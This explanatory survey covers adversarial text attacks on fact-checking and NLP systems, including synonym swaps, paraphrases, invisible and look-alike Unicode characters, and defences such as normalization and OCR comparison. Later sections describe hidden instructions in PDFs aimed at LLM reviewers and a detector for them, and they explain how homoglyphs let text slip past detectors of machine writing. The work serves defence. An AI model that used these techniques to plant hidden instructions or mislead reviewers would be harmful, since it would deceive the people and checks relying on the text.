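The first factor on the right is the chance that the attack would turn a given original into the altered text. Near-synonyms share many of their substitutes, so this factor barely separates them. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on the chance that someone would have written each original, which favours common words. FGWS also favours common words, so it will seldom restore an unusual one such as "bothersome".

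The difference hardly matters in a film review, but it can in evidence. In Abdelnabi and Fritz's King James example, the original sentence is about a single legislature for England and Scotland, and the altered sentence changes the places to Britain and Ireland. "England and Ireland" would be just as grammatical, and each version makes a different claim. Nothing in the altered sentence alone would lead a program to change the place names.

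### What tests of repair measure

Tests of repair usually measure how often the model is right afterwards. The table gives one result for each of four methods from 2020 to 2025.

| Method | Texts and attack | Without repair → with repair | Measured closeness to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common synonyms (FGWS) | IMDB reviews, PWWS | accuracy 41.0% → 75.4% | none |
| Masking and refilling words | IMDB reviews, TextFooler | accuracy 2.8% → 51.0% | none |
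| Rewriting by GPT-3.5 | AG-News items, TextFooler | accuracy 19.4% → 81.3% | none |
| ExplainableGuard | SST-2 sentences, PromptAttack | successful attacks 56.0% → 40.9% | word overlap, successful repairs only |

The rows don't form a ranking because the tests weren't equally hard. In the test of masking, TextFooler searched for words that would mislead the whole system, including the repair step. The other attacks targeted an unprotected model, and the repair came afterwards, which makes them easier to defend against.

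Accuracy also doesn't measure damage to clean text. When Mozes and colleagues applied FGWS's swaps to unaltered texts, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2. But the swaps turned a "tony hawk skating video" set to "jersey shore techno" into a "kevin pitch skating video" set to "new sea music". In another sentence, they changed a candidate's "stump speech" to "stamp words", and the classifier remained 100% confident that the sentence was positive.

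*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) describes a program that makes ten copies of a text, masks random words or inserts extra masks in each, uses the language model BERT to fill the gaps, and averages the classifier's scores over the copies. The averaging is essential, since in a smaller test with 12 candidate substitutes per word, accuracy under attack was 72% with several copies and 20% with one. The method therefore produces a classification and ten different texts, none of which is the restored original.

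In one example from Li and colleagues, a review is written by an "avid consumer of new technology" who lives in the suburbs. The attack changed "avid" to "amateur" and moved the writer to the city. Li and colleagues print four refilled copies of the review. All four still contain "amateur" and none mentions the suburbs, but each gets the correct verdict. Li and colleagues acknowledge that substitutes can survive the repair.

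*MaskPure* (2024) applies a similar procedure to every incoming text, because it is hard to tell which ones an attacker has altered. That may be acceptable for a classifier, but a reviewer would see errors introduced into evidence that nobody had altered. DiffuseDef, a later defence that *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes, removes noise from the classifier's internal representation of the text. This can improve the classifier's verdict, but it doesn't produce a repaired text.

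### Rewriting by large language models

Large language models write more fluent repairs, which makes the remaining errors harder to see. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite altered news items. Their main prompt included the correct topic, which a real defender would not know. Accuracy was 78.0% without the instruction to make the new text fit that topic, and 52.7% with a plain request for a paraphrase.

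In the report about phishing at Wiltshire Police, an attack had changed "fraud squad chief" to "deception battalion massa". GPT-3.5 turned the item into a smooth sentence that still contained "deception battalion massa", and the classifier assigned the right topic with 99.4% confidence.

A second item reported that US consumer prices had dropped as a sharp rise in energy costs reversed. The attack replaced "reversed" with "quashed", among other changes, and GPT-3.5's repair inverted the cause, stating that prices fell "due to a significant increase in energy costs". The classifier still labelled the repaired text business news with 99.9% confidence, because the topic had not changed. A current model would probably avoid this mistake, because the altered sentence still contains a hint of the reversal, but it would have to guess when a sentence supports several readings equally well.

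In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) studied privacy software that randomly replaces words with similar ones. They found that language models could infer some of the original meaning from the surrounding words. The reconstructions were always more coherent than the garbled texts, but in some settings they protected the writer's privacy better, so coherence doesn't prove that the original meaning has been restored. An attacker can also make restoration harder than random replacement does, by replacing exactly the words that state a fact.

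### ExplainableGuard

*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) adds an explanation to the repair. The system prompts DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning, to check a text's characters, words, sentence structure and meaning, decide whether someone has manipulated it, and return a cleaned version with a short justification. When GPT-3.5-turbo classified the cleaned texts in tests, attacks succeeded less often on all four datasets, but they still succeeded 10% to 49% of the time.

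Guan and colleagues also compared the cleaned texts with the originals using BLEU, a measure of overlap in single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The average score ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 on short texts and was 0.62 on IMDB reviews. These averages include only the repairs that led to a correct classification.

BLEU also gives every word the same weight, so a sentence with the wrong name can score as well as a typical repair. If a repaired sentence of ten words has one wrong word in the middle, nine of the ten words and seven of the nine pairs of adjacent words match, which gives (0.90 + 0.78) / 2 = 0.84.

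A repair is less trustworthy when several words would fit. ExplainableGuard changed "a four-year-old gurl" to "girl", which is safe. It also repaired a review that calls a film "really sad, and touching", criticises the ending, and concludes "except for that, I hate the movie". DeepSeek-Reasoner replaced "hate" with "love" because "hate" contradicted the rest of the review. The inference is reasonable, although "like" or "enjoyed" would also fit. The same reasoning is risky when the text is evidence, because an unexpected statement may be what the reviewer needs to see.

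A model can restore a word correctly and still explain the change incorrectly. DeepSeek-Reasoner corrected "gaol" to "goal" and called them homophones, but "gaol" is pronounced like "jail".

Two people rated the explanations for 40 repairs. For 72.5% of the repairs, at least one rater would have trusted the system on similar texts, compared with 42.5% for a version without step-by-step reasoning. The raters saw the altered text, the cleaned text and the explanation, but not the original. The explanations were convincing, but all 40 repairs had succeeded, so the ratings don't measure whether people would recognise a wrong one.

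### When the fact is no longer in the text

A near-synonym at least stays close to the word it replaced. Abdelnabi and Fritz's fluent paraphrase of the sentence about Murda Beatz leaves out his real name and gives a repair program no clue to what it was. The paraphrase could have come out the same whatever his name was, so the term P(altered | original) in Bayes' rule is equal for every name.

A language model might supply "Shane Lee Lindstrom" from its training data, but the reviewer would have to check the name like any other claim.

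Paraphrases of this kind did nearly as much damage as the imperceptible changes. When they replaced the originals, KGAT's accuracy fell to 51.0% on supported claims and 54.3% on refuted ones. The method fails when every paraphrase the model generates still contains the fact. Automated rewriting has advanced since then. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that fluent rewrites of claims mislead modern fact-checking systems far more often than word swaps do.

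Checking whether each sentence is true would not expose an omission. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a logically sound claim can still mislead because readers infer more than it states. A reader of the shortened sentence may conclude that Wikipedia does not give the producer's real name.

Language models are also poor at detecting missing text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked which lines were gone. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40.0% on code changes. These were mid-2025 models, and newer ones may do better. An ordinary file-comparison program would find every missing line, but it too needs the original.

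Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a less direct comparison, in which language models checked clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. The researchers compared each model's scores for a flawed note and its intact version. Eight designs ranked the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered content, and 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Chance is 50%.

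Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which let the model reason more, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions take their list of facts from the transcript, and a fact-checker who has only the altered page has no equivalent record.

### Finding another copy

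If the text no longer contains the original wording, the wording has to come from somewhere else.

| Where to look | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Page history | The site keeps old versions and lets reviewers see them | Most sites publish no history, and administrators can remove versions |
| Archived copy | An archive saved the page before the change | Archives miss obscure, recent and paywalled pages |
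| Signed or hashed original | The publisher signed or hashed the text before the change, and someone kept a copy | The check shows that a text has changed but cannot reproduce it |
| Independent source | Another source established the same fact on its own | It supplies the fact, not the wording, and sources often copy one another |

Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its pages and can display two of them side by side. For the Murda Beatz page, that comparison would immediately show that an editor had removed the name. On a busy page, the same change could be among hundreds of harmless edits. The page history also won't show tampering with a fact-checking system's stored copy. Fetching the page again would replace the altered copy.

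A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and changing even one letter produces a different code. A reviewer can use it to confirm that an archived copy is the original, provided the attacker could not replace the hash as well. A digital signature makes this harder to do, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether the text is true. Code review is the best equipped of the settings considered here, since version-control systems such as Git identify each saved version by a hash and normally keep the earlier ones.

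Independent sources can make repair unnecessary. Abdelnabi and Fritz recommend using several sources and compare this to the two-source rule in journalism. In their tests, the paraphrases had almost no effect when the originals stayed in the collection, with accuracy at 88.8% on supported claims and 71.0% on refuted ones. But those originals were intact copies of the same sentences. An independent article might not mention the missing fact, and a site that copies Wikipedia automatically might reproduce the altered version.

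All these routes work only if an unaltered version once existed outside the attacker's control. Content moderators and peer reviewers often can't assume that one did. A user may have swapped the words in a post before publishing it, and a researcher may have left an unfavourable result out of a manuscript before submitting it. Even when a clean copy exists, a reviewer may not find it in time. Without that copy, a system can mark the words that look wrong, but any replacement it showed would be a guess presented as evidence, so it can often offer only a warning for substituted or rewritten text.

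## Invisible and look-alike characters

When a perturbation changes only character codes, the wording on the screen stays the same, so a defender can usually find the change and often undo it. Nearly all software takes these codes from Unicode, a standard that calls them code points. For example, Latin o is U+006F and Cyrillic о is U+043E.

Display software applies control codes, such as one that makes the following words run from right to left, but a tokenizer normally receives the codes unprocessed. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) divides the mismatches between displayed and stored text into four classes. The table applies each class to "Lindstrom", the surname in the Wikipedia sentence that refutes the claim about Murda Beatz.

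| Class | What a person sees | What the tokenizer receives | Artifact in the code points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | Lindstrom | "Lind", a zero-width space, "strom" | U+200B inside a word |
| Homoglyph | Lindstrom | "Lindstr", Cyrillic о, "m" | U+043E among Latin letters |
| Reordering control | Lindstrom | a right-to-left override, "mortsdniL", an end marker | U+202E and U+202C in English text |
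| Deletion control | Lindstrom | "Lindx", a backspace, "strom" | U+0008 |

Many newer tokenizers break unfamiliar characters into bytes instead of replacing them with a placeholder. A zero-width space takes up three bytes, so a text full of them can produce far more tokens than its visible length suggests.

*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) measured how often clean and heavily altered texts were cut off by a model's 512-token limit. The limit cut off 5.2% of the clean texts, 87.3% of those with homoglyphs and 99.4% of those with zero-width spaces. Because these characters inflate the token count, a program can check for an unusually high count without looking for any particular character. The inflation may also cause the model to miss a fact near the end of a passage.

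### How the classes differ in practice

Most invisible characters are used for typesetting. The zero-width non-joiner keeps two letters from merging into one shape, and the zero-width space marks a point where a line may break. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identified 24 zero-width characters that could mislead a language system, so filtering only the best-known one is not enough. It also describes a 2018 phishing campaign that used such characters inside malicious web addresses to get past Microsoft's Office 365 filters.

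Whether two characters are homoglyphs depends on the font. The Unicode Consortium publishes separate lists of characters that should look identical and characters that people tend to confuse. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (Wen, Zhu and Chen, 2024) leaves out the merely confusable characters because their similarity varies with the font and the viewer.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact in text messages sent by SMS and by the newer RCS standard, and that the messages looked the same on Android and iOS.

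Reordering controls exist because Arabic and Hebrew text runs right to left but often contains words in Latin script, which run left to right. These controls can also deceive people. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, showed that controls in a program's comments can make a code reviewer see different code from what the compiler processes. Dozens of compilers, editors and code repositories received patches after he and his colleagues reported the problem.

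Deletion controls are the least practical for an attacker. In Boucher's tests, they left visible marks in most web browsers, and most systems drop the deleted text when someone copies a passage. An attacker would generally have to send the code points straight to the model.

### Damage to translation and classification

Boucher and colleagues attacked five open models and three commercial ones, with up to five changes per text. Their search program needed only the model's output. In one example, tokenizing errors changed the meaning of a translation. Facebook's translation model correctly translated "And I think about my father" into French. After the researchers put a zero-width joiner behind the "a" of "about", the French sentence contained "bout", a French word for "end". In another version, they placed one invisible character after "think" and another inside "father". The translation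 then mentioned "masse adipeuse", or fatty tissue, apparently because "father" had been split into "fat" and "her". The BLEU score was 100 for the clean sentence, 19.3 with one invisible character and 12.4 with two.

Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on it, probably because its tokenizer ignores them.

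The task closest to fact-checking was textual entailment, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack produced the researchers' chosen label in up to 80.0% of cases. The rate without any changes was about 33%, because one of the three target labels was always the correct one. The attack still succeeded in up to 79.6% of cases when the search program received only the model's final label, without its probabilities. A commercial service would therefore gain little protection by hiding the probabilities.

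Abdelnabi and Fritz used the same kind of search on fact-checking evidence and noticed that it often altered names and main verbs, the words the claim depended on. A detector could reasonably give more weight to an odd character in a name than to one in a connecting word.

### Hiding pages from search engines

A fact-checking system can also miss evidence because the search engine fails to match an altered page with the query. *Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023) extended the attacks to search engines, and Boucher's thesis gives detailed results. The researchers put 100 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia on their own website, each in one clean version and seven altered ones. For each kind of alteration, they searched for the article's unaltered title among only the pages altered in that way. They counted a page as hidden if the search engine had indexed it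 but did not list it on the first page of results.

| Perturbation | Indexed pages hidden from Google | Indexed pages hidden from Bing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 100% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1% | 100% |
| Zero-width space | 100% | 100% |
| Homoglyphs | 100% | 100% |
| Right-to-left override | 100% | 79% |
| Backspace | 100% | 60% |
| Delete character | 96% | 71% |

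Google evidently handled joiners and non-joiners but not the zero-width space, which is also invisible. Perhaps it had to handle the first two because several languages need them.

The test was extreme because the alterations ran through the whole text. The program also chose homoglyphs at random, so some of them probably looked odd. Some pages never entered Google's index, even after a year of trying. Both companies may also have changed their systems since then.

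Boucher then gave altered article titles to two chatbots of the time, Google's Bard and Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. Homoglyphs and right-to-left overrides almost always disrupted the list of web sources the chatbots cited. The other perturbations did so less than half as often.

### Checking one word step by step

Suppose a fact-checking system retrieves the sentence about Shane Lee Lindstrom with a Cyrillic о in the surname. A checking program should first save an untouched copy of the sentence and list its code points. Eight of the surname's nine letters are in the basic Latin range, and the other is the Cyrillic о, U+043E. In UTF-8, the most common way of storing Unicode, the altered surname takes ten bytes instead of nine.

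Next, the program removes invisible characters and carries out any deletions. This changes nothing here, but it would fully restore the versions with a zero-width space or a backspace.

The program then applies Unicode's bidirectional algorithm, the rules that display software uses to order characters, and saves the letters in the order they appear on screen. For example, "mortsdniL" becomes "Lindstrom". This would also reverse ordinary Hebrew, which computers store in reading order but display from right to left, so in multilingual text the program should undo only explicit direction overrides.

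The fourth step is Unicode normalization, which gives equivalent characters the same code points. *Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences should always look the same, such as é stored as one character or as an e plus a separate accent. Compatibility equivalents share a meaning but may look different, such as an ordinary A and the wide A in East Asian fonts. The NFKC form of normalization removes both kinds of difference, but it leaves the Cyrillic о unchanged because Unicode treats it as a letter of another alphabet, not a variant of the Latin o.

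Creanga and Dinu (2026) demonstrated this limit in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, using a RoBERTa classifier that detects machine-written text. When they replaced 20% of the characters with homoglyphs, the detection rate fell from 100% to 59%. Normalizing the text with NFKC made no difference. When they instead mapped common look-alikes to Latin letters before tokenization, only 2% of the texts escaped detection.

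NFKC can also damage evidence. It turns a raised 2 into an ordinary one, so "10²" becomes "102". *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a system for cleaning up scanned books that uses NFKC only to decide whether two passages match. The system never stores the converted text or shows it to readers.

To identify the Cyrillic letter, the program needs the Unicode Consortium's confusables file, which pairs characters with their look-alikes. The file has about 6,565 mappings, according to the blogger paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Using these mappings, a program replaces each character in a word with a standard look-alike to produce the word's "skeleton". In an example from UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Security Overview*, "paypal.com" with one Cyrillic а has the same skeleton as the real address.

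The clean and altered versions of "Lindstrom" also share a skeleton, "Lindstrorn", which ends in rn because the confusables file treats m as a look-alike of rn. If the claim or another source contains the clean name, the match reveals the swap. But the skeleton is not suitable to show a reviewer. As paultendo points out, the file is meant for detection, not normalization. It can even conflict with NFKC normalization, which changes the long s (ſ) of old printed books to s, while the file changes it to f.

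Finally, the program checks for words that mix scripts, which it can do without a second copy of the name. Boucher notes that multilingual writers often mix languages in a sentence but rarely mix alphabets within a word. "Hello папа" is ordinary, but папа with a Latin a is suspicious. The altered surname has eight Latin letters and one Cyrillic, so the program flags it. Since most of the letters are Latin, the program can replace the Cyrillic о with a Latin o, restoring the exact original.

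This check misses a word spelled entirely in look-alikes from another alphabet, such as "scope" in Cyrillic letters, because the word contains only one script. It also misses look-alikes within one alphabet, such as the final i in "paypai", which scammers used in 2000 to imitate PayPal.

How much a program can restore depends on the perturbation. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) removed zero-width characters, replaced homoglyphs using a short table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC. This restored 97% of the texts with zero-width characters byte for byte, but only 31% of those with homoglyphs. In the other 3% of the zero-width texts, NFKC had changed characters that were in the original.

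The full confusables file removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the short table. But with the full file, four of the nine detectors of machine-written text that Shill and Nandi tested wrongly flagged more clean human writing, probably because the file also rewrites ordinary characters, including m and the digit 1. The short table did not increase false alarms for any of the detectors.

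*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned version, raising an alert when they differ, and logging every character the program removed or replaced. A reviewer could then see what the program changed and the evidence for the change. Boucher and colleagues also tested OCR on their examples as a more general fix.

### Innocent uses

All of these characters have legitimate uses, so their position matters more than their presence.

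| Character | Innocent use | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width joiner | combining emoji, such as a woman and a laptop into a woman at a computer | inside an English word |
| Zero-width non-joiner | separating parts of Persian words | inside an English word |
| Zero-width space | marking possible line breaks in Thai, Khmer, Myanmar and Japanese | inside a short English word |
| Direction controls | keeping Latin names and punctuation in place in Arabic or Hebrew | in a text written only in English |
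| Cyrillic or Greek letters | names, quotations, formulas | a single letter inside a Latin word |

In Persian, removing a non-joiner can introduce a spelling error. The word *mi-khāham*, "I want", has one after the prefix *mi-*, and without it the prefix joins to the verb. The Unicode Consortium's security standard therefore allows joining controls, such as the non-joiner, only in limited contexts. A program that follows this approach would keep the character in *mi-khāham* and flag it in "Lindstrom".

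Some invisible characters get into a text by accident. *Institutional Books* notes that OCR software sometimes inserts zero-width spaces inconsistently. A fact-checker who works with scanned newspapers or court records may therefore see many harmless ones.

The check for mixed scripts also needs exceptions. According to UnicodeFYI's *mixed script detection*, the check ignores characters that many scripts share and accepts the usual Japanese mixture of kanji, hiragana and katakana. Normalizing the text before this check can cause false alarms. The abbreviation "µg", for microgram, usually contains a micro sign, which counts as a shared character. NFKC replaces the sign with the Greek letter mu, and "μg" then looks like a mixture of Greek and Latin. In a medical article, the check could then flag every dose given in micrograms.

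*Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, the companion website to *Bad Characters*, cautions that a defence suited to English text may be wrong for a multilingual search engine. Removing zero-width characters outside emoji is a fairly safe default for an English-language newsroom, but a moderator of Persian or Khmer posts needs rules for each language.

Leaving the characters in can also harm innocent writers. Shill and Nandi inserted zero-width characters into human-written documents, and one detector of machine-written text then wrongly flagged 98% of them, at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Cleaning the texts first brought the rate back to 1%. The test documents contained far more invisible characters than a few stray OCR errors would leave, so the ordinary risk is probably much lower.

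### Newer carriers

Unicode contains other invisible characters that can carry a hidden message. Tag characters correspond to the basic Latin alphabet but display nothing. They are now mainly used in emoji for regional flags, such as Scotland's. Variation selectors choose between versions of a character, such as a plain or a coloured heart. A single selector after an emoji is normal, but a long run of selectors, or a string of tag characters outside a flag, is a strong sign of manipulation. Both can be found by listing the text's code points.

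*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether five leading models would follow instructions hidden in invisible characters. OpenAI's models were better at decoding zero-width characters, and Anthropic's were better at decoding tag characters, so a company cannot assume that results from one model will hold for another. As in Chen and colleagues' tests of search agents, the hidden text adds a message for the model rather than concealing facts from it.

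### How language models cope

The evidence on recent models is thinner for altered facts. *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests language models as fact-checkers, using 17 manipulations that include homoglyphs. *DECEIVE-AFC* describes homoglyphs as particularly effective at misleading such systems. Its example replaces n with ñ, however, which a reader can see, so the results are not limited to imperceptible changes.

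In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested OpenAI models on 300 JavaScript programs. They altered each program at five levels with each class of perturbation and asked the models whether the code matched its description. The correct answer was always yes. The two versions of GPT-3.5 got worse as the number of changes grew. At the lowest level of homoglyphs, they were right 84% and 87% of the time. GPT-4o almost always answered no, giving only 10 to 15 correct answers out of 1,500 for each class.

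Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had a built-in safeguard against unusual characters. Their test could not confirm this because it allowed only yes-or-no answers, which don't show whether the model detected the characters or misread the code. The difference matters to reviewers because a model that reports strange characters warns them instead of just giving a wrong verdict.

Newer chatbots can often read text that contains common homoglyphs. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, tested homoglyphs as a way to make homework harder to solve with AI. ChatGPT and Gemini answered a well-known textbook question correctly even when look-alikes replaced nearly all its characters and made it hard for people to read. The models seemed to recognise the question from their training data.

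That ability became a weakness when the researchers changed a detail of a familiar question and wrote the new detail with a rarer look-alike character. In one puzzle, a person would read "6-gallon jug", but Gemini solved the textbook version, which has an 8-gallon jug. The researchers misled ChatGPT and Gemini on each of the 69 questions with a few such characters, and sometimes just one, though they sometimes needed several attempts.

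These were homework questions, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens with news evidence. In fact-checking, though, a model that cannot read the characters in a newly reported figure might fill in an older figure from its training data. The number of altered characters would then be a poor guide to the danger. In Creanga and Dinu's test of the RoBERTa detector, an average of about 15 ordinary homoglyphs per text let only 13% of the texts escape detection.

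A model may also output a warning about the text and guess anyway. In one of Alexander and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT wrote that a couple of symbols seemed not to have displayed correctly, and then solved the standard version of the problem. Such a warning is a good reason to check the code points, but a fact-checking system that passed on only the final answer would lose it.

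## Restoring text with optical character recognition

Checks on code points depend on lists of invisible characters, look-alikes and scripts, and these lists can have gaps. OCR does not need a list because it reads the image of the text, as a reviewer does. It should therefore recover the words the reviewer sees, whatever codes produced them. For this reason, Abdelnabi and Fritz proposed using OCR in fact-checking.

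### Drawing the text and reading it back

Suppose the sentence about Shane Lee Lindstrom contains a Cyrillic о in the surname and a zero-width space after "Lind". The program first stores the original codes for later use. It then applies any direction or deletion codes, as display software would, and draws the sentence in black on white.

An OCR model expects an image of a fixed size, and shrinking a long text to fit would make the letters hard to read, so the program has to draw the text across several images. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) warn in *When Vision Fails* that this can split a word in two, and that joining the pieces may then add a false space. Because homoglyphs depend on the font, the program should ideally use the one that the reviewer sees.

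Next, the OCR software reads the image. It doesn't pick up the zero-width space, which left no mark there. An English recogniser can only read the Cyrillic о as a Latin letter. The English model of Tesseract, a widely used free OCR program, has just 111 possible outputs for each position (Song and Shmatikov, 2018, *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*). The result is "Lindstrom" in ordinary letters. The program passes this text to the verifier in place of the original codes, without anyone having to retrain it.

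Boucher tested the method on an English-to-French translation model, with 500 altered sentences for each of the four classes of imperceptible perturbation. He drew the sentences in Unifont, a free font that covers most of Unicode, and read them with a version of Tesseract tuned to that font. The method stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs.

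Ordinary code did part of the restoration. Boucher's program carried out the control sequences before it drew the image, so the reorderings and deletions were already gone when Tesseract read the text. OCR had a larger role with homoglyphs, but it protected against them only partly. Tesseract misread them more often than ordinary letters, and the translations got worse as the number of homoglyphs rose.

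Tesseract also misread some unaltered sentences, which lowered the translator's BLEU score on clean text by 6.2%. Boucher expected better OCR to reduce this loss. But every text would go through OCR and risk being misread, even though most incoming texts are clean. A fact-checking system can avoid these misreadings by giving the verifier the original codes and using OCR only to check them.

### A mismatch as the alarm

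For this check, the program compares the OCR text with the encoded text. In the altered surname, it finds a zero-width space with no counterpart in the image, and a Cyrillic letter where the OCR text has a Latin one. It can point the reviewer to both places without being programmed to look for specific kinds of alteration.

An OCR error also produces a difference, and therefore a false alarm. If the software reads each word correctly with probability p, independently of the other words, the chance of at least one false mismatch in a clean text of n words is

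1 − pⁿ.

If optical character recognition (OCR) reads each word correctly with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 18% in a 20-word sentence and 99.8% on a 600-word page. With a probability of 0.999, the chances are 2% and 45%. Real errors are not independent, so the true figures will differ, but a program that reported every mismatch between the OCR output and the input text would flag a large share of long documents.

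One way to sort the alarms is to check the character codes in the mismatched word. If the characters are all ordinary Latin letters, the OCR software probably misread a clean word. If any character is invisible or comes from another alphabet, the mismatch deserves attention.

Newer models make fewer errors, but some are less accurate on certain kinds of words. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, copied text from computer-generated images of pages. The paper studies a different defence, which turns untrusted text into images because models are less likely to obey an instruction in an image. The models copied 97.2% to 100% of the words correctly. On words that contained a digit, an @ sign or the start of a web address, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 100%, but Claude Haiku 4.5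 scored 92.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 92.5%.

Many of these errors were in long runs of digits, where a model miscounted the zeros or swapped two digits. Accuracy was higher for email addresses, with 906 of 914 correct. A mismatch check that used one of the weaker models would therefore raise many of its false alarms on account numbers and similar strings, where a reviewer can't tell at a glance which version is right.

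Program code is even harder to restore accurately. To edit a file, an AI agent often has to quote the existing line exactly. When Claude Haiku 4.5 read code from images, the share of its edits that failed because the quoted text did not match the file rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. In one example, it dropped the underscore at the start of a function's name. Checking the Unicode code points directly works better for code reviewers.

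### Accent marks that mislead OCR

OCR software reads the displayed text instead of the stored text, so differences between the two don't affect it, but it can still misread what is displayed. Song and Shmatikov found in 2018 that slight changes to an image could make Tesseract output words with the opposite meaning. An attacker has less freedom when the defender renders the image, because the attacker then controls only the character codes and not the pixels.

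Boucher and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker who controls only the character codes can still fool optical character recognition. They used combining marks, which are Unicode characters that add an accent to the letter before them. The marks are small but visible, so the altered text looks slightly different from the original.

The researchers ran text through TrOCR, an OCR model from Microsoft, before passing it to IBM's toxicity classifier. The classifier correctly labeled 87.6% of the texts without added marks and 31.8% of those with up to five. Two marks were enough to lower its accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. With the same OCR step, a translation model fell from 60.9 to 24.2 on chrF, a score based on the character sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. These results come from a deliberate attack on an older OCR model. Ordinary accents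 would do less harm, and the experiment does not show how newer OCR models would perform.

People had little trouble with such texts. Boucher and colleagues surveyed 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 194 responses after a quality check. Between 93.3% and 97.9% of these readers could retype the example sentences correctly without the marks. The typical mistake was typing a similar word, such as "tube" for "tub".

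The readers also judged whether each of 12 sentences was toxic. The OCR-protected classifier had misclassified six of them, and between 93.8% and 99.0% of readers judged each of those six correctly. Agreement was lowest, at 80.4%, on a sentence complaining about a band, which people might well judge differently even without accents. The study used short, hand-picked sentences and tested only whether people understood them, not whether the accents looked suspicious.

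The attack prevents OCR from restoring the text, but OCR might still help detect the manipulation. TrOCR's output normally matched the encoded text almost exactly. With five marks, the two differed by 12 character edits on average, and a program that compared them would have found the discrepancy. Boucher and colleagues did not test this comparison.

They propose removing all combining marks from the model's input before drawing it. This does very little harm in English, but in other languages the marks can distinguish words. The Yoruba word *ọkọ* means husband and *ọkọ́* means hoe. Unicode has no single code for an o with both a dot below and an acute accent, so software has to store the accent as a combining mark, and removing it changes the word from "hoe" to "husband".

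Where the marks carry meaning, Boucher and colleagues suggest training the OCR model on altered examples, but they caution that it might then learn to recognise characters that people can no longer read. A system can limit the damage by removing marks only from the model's copy and showing the reviewer the original.

### Text in the file that is not on the page

A PDF or a web page can also contain whole sentences that readers can't see. The text may be white on a white background, tiny, outside the edges of the page or underneath a picture. A program that extracts text from the file includes these sentences, but OCR on an image of the page leaves them out.

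*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) reports how common tools handled white text and tiny text in a PDF. ChatGPT and the extraction program PyMuPDF picked up both, but Google's Gemini picked up neither, apparently because it read images of the pages. Mistral OCR ignored the hidden text when it received images but included it when it received the PDF itself. An OCR tool may therefore read the file's text, so anyone who relies on one for protection should give it images.

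Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, turned the comparison of file and page into a detector for hidden instructions to AI systems. The program works in four steps:

1. It divides the document into blocks of text and locates each block on the page.
2. It uses a small language model to compare each block with ten typical phrases, such as "give a positive review".
3. If a block resembles one of the phrases, it draws that part of the page and reads it with Tesseract.
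4. It reports the suspicious words that are in the file but missing from the OCR text.

An article about hidden instructions may quote some of them openly, and a filter that checked only the wording would flag it. PhantomLint doesn't, because OCR finds the quoted words on the page. Most OCR errors don't cause alarms either, because they occur in ordinary sentences and PhantomLint flags only suspicious phrases. The program reads only a small area at a time, since a visible copy of the same words elsewhere on the page could otherwise cause it to miss the hidden one.

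OCR can also detect text that a person would miss. Tesseract could read off-white letters on a white background, so Murray's program blurs low-contrast areas before reading them.

| Documents | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Made for the test, with instructions hidden in different ways | 26 | 26 |
| Real documents with hidden instructions | 113 | 113 |
| Real documents with visible instructions | 6 | 0 |
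| Papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference | 3,257 | 3, all false alarms |

All three false alarms came from OCR failures near wording that resembled an instruction. Two involved letters outside the English alphabet, and the third involved very small type. The false positive rate was about 0.09%. If one document in a thousand contained hidden instructions and the program caught them all, it would flag 100 manipulated and about 92 clean documents out of 100,000. More than half of its warnings would be correct, compared with less than 2% in the earlier example, where the false positive rate was 5%.

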